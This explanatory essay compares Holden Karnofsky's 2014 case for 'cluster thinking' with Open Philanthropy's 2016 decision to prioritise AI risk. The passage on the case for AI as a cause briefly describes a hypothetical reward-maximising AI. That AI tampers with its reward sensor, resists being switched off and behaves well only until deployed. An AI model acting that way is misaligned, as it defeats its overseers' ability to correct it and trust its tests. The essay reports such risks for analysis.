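# Holden Karnofsky's sequence versus cluster thinking and Open Philanthropy's turn to AI risk

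## What the 2014 essay recommends, and the exceptions it allows

In a June 2014 essay, Holden Karnofsky distinguished two ways of making decisions, which he called "sequence thinking" and "cluster thinking". A sequence thinker builds one model of the world, makes a best guess on each question in it, and acts on what the guesses imply. A cluster thinker considers the decision from several perspectives, notes what each implies, and weighs these conclusions, limiting the weight of any uncertain one. Karnofsky argued that cluster thinking is better for making final decisions. Two years later he made the risks of advanced artificial intelligence a major priority of Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker he led. Supporters of that cause have often defended it with long and uncertain chains of reasoning, which raises the question of how well the priority fits the essay.

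Karnofsky worked in finance, where he and some friends researched charities in their spare time. In 2007, according to GiveWell's *Our Story*, he and Elie Hassenfeld left their jobs, raised $300,000 from former coworkers and started GiveWell as a full-time project. GiveWell recommends charities to donors, chiefly ones that run well-evidenced health programmes in poor countries. In September 2011 it added a second line of work, GiveWell Labs, to look for giving opportunities of any form in any sector. In *Announcing GiveWell Labs*, Karnofsky (2011) promised the project about a quarter of GiveWell's research time and at least $1 million that donors had committed in advance.

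The main funder of this work was Good Ventures, the foundation that Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana, set up in 2011. In *Our Story*, Moskovitz and Tuna call an early conversation with Karnofsky a turning point. He explained that iodine in salt easily prevents a leading cause of intellectual disability, and they wondered how many other problems were like that. GiveWell Labs took the name Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014, two months after the essay. Karnofsky (2014) explained in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)* that it was then only a brand shared by GiveWell and Good Ventures. It became an independent organisation in 2017 and changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving's *Our History* puts its grants by mid-2025 at over $4 billion. Karnofsky was co-chief executive until 2023 and left in April 2024.

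### Two ways to weigh the same evidence

An organisation that will consider any cause has to compare things that have no common unit, such as handing out bednets in sub-Saharan Africa, research on risky responses to climate change, and work against the abuse of animals on factory farms. GiveWell rated options on several criteria, roughly from poor to excellent, rather than converting everything into a single measure and ranking by it. This in effect capped how far a very high score on one criterion could make up for weakness on the others. Some people found this odd in an organisation devoted to doing as much good as possible per dollar.

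GiveWell also declined to settle some of the questions that could determine a whole ranking, such as how much animals suffer compared with humans. Many people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways to do the most good, answered that question firmly and then either put animals first or dropped them. GiveWell kept animal welfare, global catastrophes and global health all under consideration. Karnofsky defended this practice in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, published on GiveWell's blog on 10 June 2014.

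A sequence argument has the form "A, and B, and C, and so on; therefore X". Karnofsky's main example is Robin Hanson's argument for cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them, in which ten propositions together imply that one should sign up. A cluster argument weighs several perspectives, some favouring X and others opposing it, and concludes X on balance after allowing for the uncertainty of each. A perspective can be an elaborate model or a crude resemblance, such as a plan's similarity to earlier plans that went badly.

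Sequence and cluster thinkers differ in how they use estimates of expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The sequence thinker acts on the final figure, whatever mixture of knowledge and guesswork went into it, while the cluster thinker first asks how robust it is. Karnofsky is careful to distinguish this from a dispute between calculation and gut feeling, since both kinds of thinker may estimate expected value and may even consider exactly the same factors.

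Karnofsky uses "robustness" to mean how likely a view is to survive more information, more perspectives and more intelligence. He concedes that this definition is loose, and he distinguishes robustness from precision. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and a charity might have, at a best guess, a 50% chance of failing for some unforeseen reason. A sequence thinker treats these two figures the same way by default, although further study would hardly change the first and could change the second a great deal.

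Cluster thinking caps the weight of arguments that are not robust. A shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty would get no more weight than a shaky argument that it is ten times as promising. Eleven days after publication, Karnofsky clarified in reply to a reader that certainty limits the weight of a perspective but does not by itself set it. Extremely uncertain arguments can matter only a little, moderately certain ones can matter a lot if they imply that something is very important, and highly certain ones can matter overwhelmingly. A cluster thinker can stop a claim from deciding the matter without believing that the claim is improbable.

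Karnofsky often pairs the cap with what he calls regression to normality, the principle that an argument needs more robust support the stranger its practical implications are. He suggests this can be pictured as adding "conventional wisdom is correct and what seems normal is good" to the perspectives being weighed. It counts like the others, and a robust enough argument can outweigh it.

### A vaccination charity against a space charity

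The essay's worked example compares two imaginary charities. Charity A vaccinates children against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea. Charity B does basic research to improve the odds that humans eventually colonise space. The sequence thinker estimates lives saved per dollar for each. The estimate for Charity A uses the cost of a vaccination and the reduction in a child's risk of death. The estimate for Charity B uses its yearly budget, the change in the odds of colonisation, and the number of saved lives that colonisation would be equivalent to. The sequence thinker then applies discounts.

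| Reason for the discount | Charity A (vaccines) | Charity B (space) |
|---|---|---|
| Costs may be understated and evidence overstated | 50% | none |
| The calculation is speculative | none | 95% |
| Doubts about the organisation's competence | 50% | 75% |
| Experts seem to prefer Charity A | none | 80% |
| Charities like A have a better track record | none | 95% |
| Share of the raw estimate that remains | 1/4 | 1/8,000 |

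The last row, which multiplies the discounts together, is not in the essay. Half of a half is a quarter, and 5% of 25% of 20% of 5% is one part in 8,000, so Charity B still wins if its raw estimate is more than 2,000 times as large as Charity A's. Suppose Charity A saves one life for every $4,000 before discounts, and so one for every $16,000 after them. Charity B then draws level if its raw estimate is one life for every $2. That figure is not hard to reach on paper when the benefit is a civilisation spread across space and the number of lives in it is a guess, though it would sound absurdly cheap for a vaccine. In Karnofsky's example, Charity B comes out ahead after all four discounts, so the sequence thinker chooses it.

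The cluster thinker starts from the same facts. The cost estimate for Charity A is very good and probably not terribly wrong, which counts strongly in its favour. The estimate for Charity B is also good, but so uncertain that the cluster thinker gives it little weight. Charity B also gets some credit for staying ahead even after the discounts. But organisational quality, expert opinion and the track record of similar charities all favour Charity A. The cluster thinker trusts each of these a fair amount, and so chooses Charity A.

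Sequence and cluster thinkers use the outside view differently. An outside view is a judgment based on expert opinion, track records or similar cases, without regard to the causal details of the case. For the sequence thinker, the experts' preference cut Charity B's score by 80%, which a large enough number elsewhere in the estimate could offset. The cluster thinker weighs that preference separately, so no number in Charity B's estimate can reduce its weight. Karnofsky accepts the odd result that, depending on how robust each claim is, "Charity A seems like the better organization" might count for as much as "Charity B's goal is 200 billion times as important".

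The example also shows how much the method leaves to judgment. Karnofsky gives no rule for how many votes each perspective gets, and he says that cluster thinking is hard to formalise. (His mathematical supplement, *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (Karnofsky, 2014), gives a rough idea of how it might be done.) His cluster thinker never forms a view on how likely or how valuable space colonisation is. This is deliberate, because he claims that the method leads to better decisions but doesn't claim that it leads to better beliefs.

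In mid-2014, in a GiveWell blog post called *The moral value of the far future*, Karnofsky applied the cap to an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom had argued that so many people could live in a colonised universe that the mere possibility of such a future outweighs all other moral considerations. Karnofsky saw no obvious flaw in the analysis, but it rested on largely speculative predictions about the distant future, so he gave it some weight and refused to let it dominate. He still called reducing global catastrophic risks, including risks from AI, a promising area for a philanthropist, though he would not call it clearly the most important one.

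### Why put a limit on an uncertain argument

Karnofsky's simplest argument is that a single bad estimate can make the result of a long chain of reasoning badly wrong. Hanson gave each of his ten propositions on cryonics a probability between 50% and 80%. If the right probability for one of them was one in 100,000, his final figure is too high by a factor of at least 50,000, however careful the other nine guesses were. Omitting a necessary condition could inflate the figure just as much. Karnofsky adds that people who overlook an obstacle, or rate a step as too likely, overestimate how well their plan will go, so correcting these errors will more often bring them back towards ordinary behaviour than push them further from it.

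He then draws an analogy with forecasting, quoting the statistician Nate Silver, who drew on the psychologist Philip Tetlock's contrast between "foxes", who combine many kinds of information, and "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea. Good forecasting systems combine several models and stop any one of them, especially a doubtful one, from overruling the rest. If one component differed from the others by a factor of ten billion, the system's builders would look for a coding error. The analogy is fair but limited, because an election forecaster soon learns from results which models deserve weight, while a donor to space colonisation may never find out.

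Karnofsky also asks the reader to imagine being drunk and following a chain of reasoning that recommends jumping from a height. A fixed limit on what any uncertain argument can justify would protect the drinker, but discounting the estimate to allow for drunkenness would not, because the same impaired mind chooses the discount. Karnofsky thinks sober people overrate their own judgment too, so nearly everyone should want some version of the limit. He similarly argues, against fanatics who let one overriding goal excuse terrible acts, that worse means require a more robust case for the ends. He concedes that a fanatic can overestimate how robust a doctrine is, and that respect for what seems normal can keep people loyal to beliefs that are normal and wrong.

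The argument most relevant to philanthropy is that most of a donation's impact will probably come from effects nobody has thought of. If Karnofsky is right about this, assigning probabilities to foreseen outcomes covers only the less important part. Expert opinion and ordinary moral rules may be better guides, because they often indicate which conclusion the unconsidered arguments would support. He compares an inexperienced donor to an amateur stock trader, who should assume that a clever idea about a share is worth nothing, however strong it seems to the trader. Someone who knows a field well has less reason to defer.

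He also thinks that cluster thinkers keep learning for longer. A sequence thinker focuses on the one or two numbers that dominate the model, which are often the hardest to learn about, such as the value of space colonisation. Most uncertain choices look close to a cluster thinker, so many kinds of new information might change the decision. Karnofsky expects this last argument to persuade the fewest readers, and he grants that some of his arguments overlap or may be partly equivalent. Together they should therefore count for less than the same number of independent arguments.

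### Where sequence thinking may lead

Karnofsky also writes that the world needs more sequence thinking, more than it needs more cluster thinking. He thinks effective altruists regress to normality too little, while most other people do it far too much. Someone who always defers to expert opinion and precedent will rarely produce an idea that challenges either. Sequence thinking means setting that deference aside for a while to see where an argument leads. It also makes assumptions explicit, so others can challenge them, and corrects the common failure to care more about larger numbers. Karnofsky thought GiveWell's cost-effectiveness estimates had probably done more good by provoking arguments among the staff than by distinguishing better charities from worse ones.

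Karnofsky thinks people who rely on sequence thinking ask naive questions at first and often understand an unfamiliar topic badly, but go deeper with study. He thinks cluster thinkers tend to hold reasonable views on topics they barely know, but improve less from there.

Unlike the points above, two further parts of the essay let a chain of reasoning settle a decision. The first follows directly from the definition of robustness. A chain that people have investigated thoroughly is no longer very uncertain, so the cap on its weight rises. In some engineering problems, the calculation is so much more robust than any other perspective that the two styles give the same answer. In less extreme cases, a person may have worked on a model's parameters until there is little left to learn in the near future, and can then reasonably give its conclusion much more weight.

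Karnofsky says he had often misjudged this because he underestimated how much work lay behind an argument. He lists ideas that first struck him as naive chains of logic but that he had come to regard as extremely important. They include the greater cost-effectiveness of aid to poor countries, the gains from letting workers move between countries, and the views of effective altruists concerned with the long-term future about which global catastrophic risks are most worrying. He does not say which risks he means. The passage shows that by June 2014, well before the AI decision, he was giving this group's judgment more credit than he once had, and that he attributed the change to the research behind it rather than to the size of the stakes.

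Karnofsky also explains how an advocate can persuade a cluster thinker who finds no fault in an argument but still gives it little weight. The advocate has to reduce the uncertainty, by improving the estimates or by finding separate reasons that support the same conclusion. Karnofsky uses his own view of aid to poor countries as an example. The basic argument, that money goes further there, persuaded him more once he learned that people he respected agreed, that even sceptical cost estimates were impressive, and that aid agencies had been behind the eradication of smallpox.

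The other exception is for what he calls novel ideas, which are promising and have a compelling logic of their own but contradict conventional wisdom. He believes that most are flawed but many contain an important insight. He therefore supports placing some bet on such an idea, even when cluster thinking suggests that it is wrong if taken literally, provided the bet helps people to test, refine and spread the idea and does not crowd out bets on more promising novel ideas. His example is early GiveWell, whose "cost per life saved" figures in 2006 and 2007 were too optimistic. Donors who followed its recommendations did less good directly than the figures implied, but their support helped GiveWell to gain influence while it improved. Acting on the same figures privately, without contributing to GiveWell's growth, might have been a mistake.

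For someone with few resources, the rule may mean making very few bets. For an organisation that expects to influence a lot of money, as GiveWell did, Karnofsky thinks it rational to support several causes at once, even if the assumptions behind them conflict. For example, the case for one cause may depend on valuing the far future highly, and the case for another on giving great weight to animal suffering.

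This exception gives a rich funder wide latitude, since a new bet seldom displaces an old one and Karnofsky sets no limit on the size of a bet. But he adds that choosing between causes calls for cluster thinking. On a plain reading, a funder may back research into a strange idea because the idea deserves a test, but should rank that idea's cause above others only if more than one perspective, or a chain of reasoning that has become robust, supports doing so.

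### GiveWell's later use of the essay

GiveWell was still drawing on the essay nine years later. Entrants in a contest it held for criticism of its work, including Noah Haber, had warned about the optimizer's curse, in which choosing the options with the highest estimates tends to favour those whose estimates are too high. Haber proposed giving each input a range of probabilities, running simulations, and choosing programmes by a low point in the results, such as the 20th percentile. GiveWell responded in December 2023 with *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*. It promised to publish ranges more routinely but declined to base decisions on the low point, preferring to correct doubtful inputs one at a time. For instance, its deworming model already cut a trial's estimate of the effect on adult income by 87%, because no other study had replicated the result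 and the effect looked implausibly large.

Neither such corrections nor a simulation of the same model can help if the model leaves out something important. GiveWell returned to Karnofsky's arguments to address that problem, saying they "still ring true" and endorsing "cluster-style thinking". Its staff also ask whether experts they trust are excited by a programme, whether the causal story is convincing and whether the managers have a good record. They do not always convert the answers into the units of the cost-effectiveness estimate. They had also consulted decision-makers in finance and philanthropy, none of whom would base a decision entirely on a quantitative model.

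Even so, GiveWell expected its best-guess estimates to remain the most important perspective and still planned to rank programmes by them. It admitted that it had no fully formed view on how to apply the other considerations consistently. The emphasis on estimates is consistent with the essay, because a fairly robust estimate deserves a lot of weight and GiveWell mostly compares health programmes, many of them supported by trials. Its former partner, Coefficient Giving, has less evidence of this kind in some of its causes. For goals such as reducing the risk of catastrophe from bioterrorism, Coefficient Giving (2025) finds formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants less informative and relies more on intermediate goals and qualitative comparisons.

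## The case that the AI decision was consistent with the essay

In his essay on GiveWell's blog, Karnofsky wrote that if he could not fault an argument but gave it little weight, readers could change his mind by making it less uncertain. Open Philanthropy spent more than two years trying to reduce uncertainty about the risks of advanced AI before it made them a major priority in May 2016. The argument that this decision was consistent with the essay relies mainly on that work.

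### From a first look to a priority

In January 2014, staff began a "shallow investigation", a brief look at a cause to decide whether it deserved a longer one. They already knew the arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous, and wanted to find out why mainstream computer scientists had engaged so little with those arguments. Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the write-up of this investigation, lists the senior computer scientists Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Tom Dietterich of Oregon State among the people staff consulted.

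In June 2014, the month of the essay, Karnofsky guessed that computer scientists' inaction on AI risk was not justified. They might have had good reasons to think that nothing needed doing yet, or they might never have looked into the matter. He wrote that he hoped to make AI a priority if his guess was right. His note appeared in GiveWell's *Potential global catastrophic risk focus areas* (2014), a post by his colleague Alexander Berger, who was more doubtful. Berger ranked AI behind biosecurity (pandemics and biological weapons) and geoengineering research. He was inclined to defer to the majority of AI researchers, who did not seem to regard powerful autonomous systems as a substantial risk. He still thought it might be worth paying for a rigorous public assessment, because he had not seen one by credible AI researchers that supported the majority's lack of concern.

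Later in 2014, Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how AI far more capable than humans might escape human control. Karnofsky recalls in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* that he had expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it, but it attracted a good deal of favourable attention, and Russell agreed that giving AI systems the right values was a real problem. Staff also looked for the best criticisms and found most of them unconvincing, partly because many critics attacked the idea of conscious machines with hostile emotions, whereas Bostrom worried about a machine that does harm by pursuing a badly specified goal.

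The staff then paused, because the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run non-profit, was planning a conference on the subject in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Two people attended for Open Philanthropy. Afterwards many prominent researchers signed an open letter calling for work to make AI "robust and beneficial", and Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million to fund that work. In March 2015, Open Philanthropy called the conference "a major update" and judged the cause highly important. It still put biosecurity first, and it did not know how much remained for other funders to do after Musk's gift.

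The open letter was weaker evidence than this suggests. Its wording was broad, and nobody at Open Philanthropy knew how many signers meant to endorse research on losing control of advanced AI. Coefficient Giving argued that the letter gave grounds for concern either way, because the signers had either lent the worry their authority or apparently failed to think about a risk they were well placed to examine. But an observation that would favour a conclusion however it turned out cannot add much support to it.

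The institute's call for research proposals was a more informative test, because it would show whether good researchers wanted to do the work and whether anyone else would pay them. Nearly 300 applicants responded. Musk's money would cover $6 million of grants. Open Philanthropy's staff read the first proposals with the AI researcher Dario Amodei and concluded that several promising ones would go unfunded. They added $1,186,000, as GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains, and a panel of experts chose 37 projects. These ranged from systems that learn what people want by watching them to a study of how to keep AI-driven weapons under human control. The staff welcomed the variety because they thought it was too early to know which lines of research would matter.

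In September 2015, GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project update* (2015) reported that AI had risen in priority since the grant. The field was growing fast enough that it might need a full-time specialist. Daniel Dewey, who had helped run the call for proposals, began surveying the field on a trial basis. That year Karnofsky also came to expect transformative AI sooner than before.

Several of these steps could have lowered the priority of AI risk. The researchers might have produced a good answer to Bostrom, or Musk's gift might have paid for everything worth funding. Open Philanthropy also waited before committing, as one would expect if it thought large stakes were not enough.

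### A forecast at two levels of confidence

Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (May 2016) defined "transformative AI" as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system might qualify by doing everything human scientists do to develop some momentous technology, or by doing the work that makes up most full-time jobs at a cost similar to that of human workers. It would not need to be conscious or to match people at everything.

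Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years at "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". He was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would arrive at 10% or more, and highly confident that it would arrive at 1% or more. This applies the essay's idea of robustness to a number. Someone who acts only on highly robust claims can use the 1% and ask whether the stakes are more than 100 times those of another cause. With the 10%, the stakes would need to be only more than ten times as large.

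Karnofsky started with expert surveys but gave them little weight in the end. In the one he found most useful, by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, leading AI researchers gave the year by which they saw a 10% chance of machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034, both within his 20 years. But he thought most respondents had answered off the cuff, and that people enthusiastic about AI might have been more likely to respond. Trends in computing were even less useful. Computers might already have had the raw processing power of a human brain, but that was little evidence of what anyone could program them to do.

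He relied more on long discussions with Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, three researchers he knew well. They and three others drew up an unpublished list of the kinds of reasoning that humans could do and AI could not. A long list, with each item needing its own breakthrough, would have suggested slow progress. The researchers did not think the list was clearly long, and thought that many of the problems might have overlapping solutions or be solved by extending deep learning, the method behind most of AI's recent successes. The best error rate in one image-recognition contest had fallen from 28.2% in 2010, before researchers adopted deep learning, to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained human. Overall, the group's views pointed to a probability of 10% or more.

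Karnofsky had previously argued against "Pascal's mugging", in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff is supposed to settle what we do, including about AI in particular. He now explained why he thought this case was different. His 10% came from an investigation that might have produced a lower figure, for instance if the list of unsolved problems had been longer or more varied, and not from being unable to prove that the probability was lower. It was also large enough for him to distinguish from other probabilities. He gave no more than 5% to meat grown from stem cells becoming competitive with ordinary meat within 20 years, and the same to a highly effective drug against a broad range of cancers.

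He added that bringing his estimate below 10% would probably take at least another six to twelve months of work. This closely matches the essay's exception for a chain of reasoning that someone has investigated thoroughly. But Karnofsky conceded that the estimate depended on many undocumented conversations and that he therefore could not expect to convince outsiders. The estimate may have been moderately robust for him but much less robust for anyone relying only on his post.

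### The case for AI as a cause

A second post from the same day, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, shares its main title with the earlier write-up. In it, Karnofsky judged AI by Open Philanthropy's usual criteria of importance, neglectedness and tractability. He expected AI to do much more good than harm, but considered it an important cause because people might misuse very powerful systems, or such systems might cause a catastrophe by accident. His example of an accident was a system trained to maximise a reward signal. Within a video game, it can only raise its score by playing better. A more capable system acting in the real world might learn to tamper with the sensor that reports the reward and to stop anyone from switching the system off. It could pass every test and start to behave this way only after its makers had deployed it.

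On neglectedness, Karnofsky found that only a few organisations were working to reduce these risks, and that few of their staff were mainstream AI researchers. Musk had turned his attention to OpenAI, then a new non-profit AI company, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on that scale.

Tractability had long been his main reservation. He had thought that transformative AI could easily be more than a century away, and that AI would change so much before then that technical work done now would be useless. He gave this objection less weight once he thought there was a real chance of transformative AI within 20 years, because the sooner it arrives, the more likely it is to use methods like today's. Conversations with researchers had also persuaded him that some technical problems were worth working on whatever the timing.

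Before publishing, Open Philanthropy asked to speak with 35 AI researchers its staff did not already know well, and spoke with 25 of them. The staff tried particularly hard to find sceptics. About three-quarters of the 25 were tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories. The staff found fewer strong sceptics than they expected, and most of the researchers seemed broadly supportive of Open Philanthropy's views and goals. Karnofsky said the conversations made him slightly more positive about the cause.

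The outreach to AI researchers is decent evidence that people in the field did not find the plans absurd, but much weaker evidence about whether the risks were real. A few well-known researchers whom the staff suspected of being highly sceptical declined to talk, so the sample probably leaned towards agreement. The conversations were confidential and often short, and most of the researchers had not thought much about the risks. Some may also have been polite because Open Philanthropy was a possible funder.

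Karnofsky's plans allowed somewhat for this uncertainty. He preferred work that would be useful in many different futures to work that relied on a precise prediction. His main aim was to increase the number of people, especially those with technical training, who were thinking about the risks, because they could be valuable later even if their first projects came to nothing. Cluster thinking supports a similar approach to AI policy. Someone who considers several ways that events might go will notice some in which a modest policy or technical success matters a lot even though a harder success never follows. A careful sequence thinker could include these possibilities in a single model, but they are easy to leave out, and without them the modest success can seem to achieve nothing unless the harder one follows.

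Karnofsky planned to make AI a larger "bet" than any other cause that year, though he meant mainly a bet of senior staff time. He saw few grants ready to make, and he planned a formal review after about a year. A bet that consists largely of learning fits well with the essay's exception for novel ideas. But that exception does not cover a bet that displaces more promising ones, and Karnofsky said that staff time was scarcer than money. GiveWell had already admitted, in September 2015, that staff could have spent less time on the Future of Life Institute grant and got further with their search for a biosecurity specialist, which was then their top priority.

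### Keeping one argument from taking the whole budget

If AI was an outlier in importance, someone might reasonably ask why Open Philanthropy did not give it everything. Karnofsky answered the general form of this question in *Worldview Diversification* (December 2016). He used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving. For example, GiveWell estimated that its top charity could prevent the loss of a year of human life for about $100, while campaigns against cages for hens seemed to achieve the equivalent of a year of hen life for about a cent. The campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar if a year of life matters equally for hens and humans, but no good if hens do not matter morally. A funder who picked the worldview that seemed most likely would therefore spend either all of its money on the hens or none of it.

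Karnofsky proposed putting substantial resources behind each worldview that he found highly plausible, partly because of diminishing returns. He guessed that in causes such as AI, giving ten times as much would achieve only about twice as much. Suppose a funder has ten equal sums to divide among ten worldviews, and one sum does five units of good in the best worldview and one unit in each of the others. Spending all ten sums on the best would achieve twice five, or ten units, while spending one on each would achieve five plus nine, or fourteen.

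Mistakes in the estimates strengthen the argument. Karnofsky imagined that one unknown worldview of the ten is really worth 1,000 units and another is worth nothing. Spreading the money across all ten is then certain to capture the 1,000, while spending it all on one has a one-in-ten chance of capturing 2,000. That chance is worth about 200 on average.

However, this arithmetic alone does not justify dividing the money if one worldview is far better than the rest. In the simple version of the example, concentrating the money is better once the best worldview is more than nine times as good as each of the others, and Karnofsky acknowledged that a difference of several orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns. Advocates of focusing on the far future claim differences of that size. He noted that some of them would favour it even if the arguments for it had a 99% chance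 of being misguided. He replied that his own uncertainty was different in kind, "probably something along the lines of cluster thinking", and that he tended to regard the plausible worldviews as roughly comparable in expected value.

This is the clearest link between the essay and Open Philanthropy's later practice. The calculation favours spreading the money only if each worldview's claims have already been kept within a modest range, and Karnofsky appealed to cluster thinking to limit them. He also offered an argument that does not require the worldviews to be comparable. If people with different values had to agree on rules before knowing which of them would be rich, they might agree that the rich one should also fund the others' causes, up to the point of diminishing returns. By the same rough guess about returns, the rich one would give up only about half of what they could have achieved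 for their own cause, while the others would gain a great deal.

Karnofsky thought AI spending would reach strongly diminishing returns somewhere beyond tens of millions of dollars a year. He also named AI as a cause in which Open Philanthropy would more likely than not have no impact. Spreading money across causes limited the loss from such a failure. But spreading money does not explain why AI took priority for staff time, and the post appeared seven months after that decision.

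### How much the stakes decided

Some of what Karnofsky wrote in 2016 sounds more like the essay's sequence thinker than its cluster thinker. After saying that Open Philanthropy was working in an expected-value framework, he argued that the stakes in AI were so much higher than in any of its US policy causes that the difference "more than compensates" for a discount such as a 10% chance of being relevant within 20 years. The essay's sequence thinker reasons the same way about the space charity.

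Karnofsky designed the cap to contain shaky claims of astronomical differences, whereas AI's stakes, discounted to 10%, only need to be more than ten times as high as the alternatives'. When Open Philanthropy looked for the best imaginable outcomes in US policy, it considered reforms worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and a change on the scale of the industrial revolution would be worth well over ten times that. The cap also lets a moderately certain argument count for a lot. On timing, then, his reasoning follows his own rules.

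But the argument depends on more than the timing of transformative AI. For a grant to reduce the risk, transformative AI must also bring a danger that people would not otherwise avert, and work done now must make a difference to it. Karnofsky did not say how robust he considered either claim. His rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely overall, given the precautions he expected people to take. He had encountered very large differences of opinion on the subject and could imagine changing his own view significantly within a year. By the essay's definition, a view that may well change within a year is not robust. The danger of misuse separately supports the cause, since it does not depend on anyone losing control of an AI system, but he described his ideas for addressing it as preliminary.

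Karnofsky had also appealed to the stakes from the start, writing in June 2014 that they were large enough to justify some work on AI even if it had a fairly low probability of having any impact. The write-up of the shallow investigation contains a similar argument, that extreme uncertainty favours preparing for a risk when the risk is plausible and the stakes are extremely large. This is enough to justify a small exploratory bet under the essay's exception for novel ideas, but ranking AI above other causes needed more support. The two years of work made the forecast considerably firmer and the case for useful research somewhat firmer, but left the size of the accident risk very much in dispute.

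### The forecast ten years later

Half of the 20 years in Karnofsky's forecast had passed by May 2026, and AI progress since 2016 makes his estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 look cautious. The forecast is hard to score because it is compatible with transformative AI either arriving by then or not. Later progress also can't show how robust the estimate was in 2016, since a poorly supported guess can turn out well.

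The forecast also covered only when powerful AI might arrive. If transformative AI came before 2036 and caused no catastrophe, Karnofsky's view of the timing would look good, but the accident risk might have been small all along, or large and averted, perhaps with help from researchers Open Philanthropy had funded. Early arrival would more directly support the claim that the cause was tractable, because research begun in 2016 was more likely to apply to transformative AI if it came soon.

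## The case that Karnofsky's standards changed

Four months after he made AI a major priority, Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had become more positive about AI risk as a cause, about the effective altruists who promoted it, and about speculative projects that rely on reasoning more than on trial and error. He called these changes a major reason why Open Philanthropy had taken on work in these areas. The investigation of AI risk may therefore have satisfied him partly because his standards had become less demanding.

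Karnofsky mentions the 2014 essay in the longer document behind this post, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, where he describes what he used to think. He had felt that many effective altruists accepted extraordinary claims without extraordinary evidence, and he lists the essay among three pieces he wrote on this theme with them in mind. He doesn't withdraw it, and he may have kept the rule while changing his mind about who breaks it. The dates also make it harder to compare his standards before and after he changed his mind about AI, because he places the most important part of that change between 2012 and 2015, and he wrote the essay during that period.

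### Why he turned down MIRI

Karnofsky first met people who worried about AI in 2007. Many of them supported the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then called the Singularity Institute. Its staff believed that someone might build a machine far more intelligent than humans within 20 to 100 years, and that the machine would reshape the world to suit whatever goals it had. They wanted to develop a theory of how to give it "Friendly" goals, ones reasonably in harmony with what humans want. In May 2012, Karnofsky published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute to donors.

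Karnofsky thought the plan was dangerous even if it seemed to succeed. If the institute built such a machine, had a formal argument that its goals were safe, and asked 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people to check the argument, he still put the chance of disaster above 90%, because a small error anywhere could be fatal and nobody would have tested the theory by experiment. He also thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would not matter. In his view, less general AI might change the world so much in the meantime that any theory written in 2012 would be useless.

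His best-known objection concerned the difference between a tool and an agent. Karnofsky called software like Google Maps a tool because it scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to follow it. An agent would do the same calculation and then carry out the best action itself. Since practically all existing software could run as a tool, he expected that very intelligent AI could too, and that people could use it to study safety before anyone built an agent. He complained that MIRI had hardly addressed the idea. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, devoted *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* to this one objection and thanked Karnofsky for a detailed and well-intentioned critique.

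Karnofsky also judged MIRI by its reputation and track record. It had few impressive endorsements or achievements, it seemed to avoid goals that would test its abilities, and it had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, when its budget was $541,080. He later recalled that the lack of support from relevant experts had influenced him most. He had assumed that the more important a topic was, the more likely some community of experts had studied it. He reasoned that if those experts said nothing about MIRI's arguments, they probably had a strong answer that they were not bothering to give. The tool argument was his best guess at that answer.

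Many of MIRI's supporters told Karnofsky that with stakes this high, even a tiny chance of success made the organization a good investment. He rejected this argument as a form of Pascal's mugging, and for some time he thought it was his main disagreement with them. But he noted in the critique that the most prominent people at MIRI rejected the argument too.

The critique is close to cluster thinking, a term Karnofsky first used in public two years later. He weighed a chain of reasoning against expert opinion and an organisation's record, and he refused to treat the size of the stakes as decisive. But he was rejecting an organisation and its particular theory, and he still called reducing catastrophic risks a promising cause. He suggested that donors who cared about it put their money in a fund and wait for something better than MIRI. He also said better endorsements or achievements might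 change his mind.

### What the experts' silence meant

Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. He gathered that their colleagues mostly had no interest in MIRI's questions, or feared looking unserious if they discussed them, but did not necessarily have concrete reasons to dismiss the risks. Karnofsky then skimmed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before its release and thought that it made much the same case as MIRI, only more clearly and carefully. The book's release gave AI researchers an occasion to present a decisive answer if they had one. But his friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues, and he saw no AI researcher use an argument like his own about tools and agents.

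The tool argument was also becoming weaker on its merits. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by acting and receiving rewards, which might make a good agent easier and faster to build than a good tool. Deep learning systems were extremely hard to inspect, whereas Karnofsky had guessed that people would generally be able to see how a tool reached its conclusions.

By early 2015 Karnofsky had decided that no field, academic or otherwise, had the relevant expertise. The risks from AI combined technical and social questions, did not bear directly on any near-term problem, and did not belong naturally to any branch of computer science. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought about them more than Bostrom and the relevant staff at MIRI.

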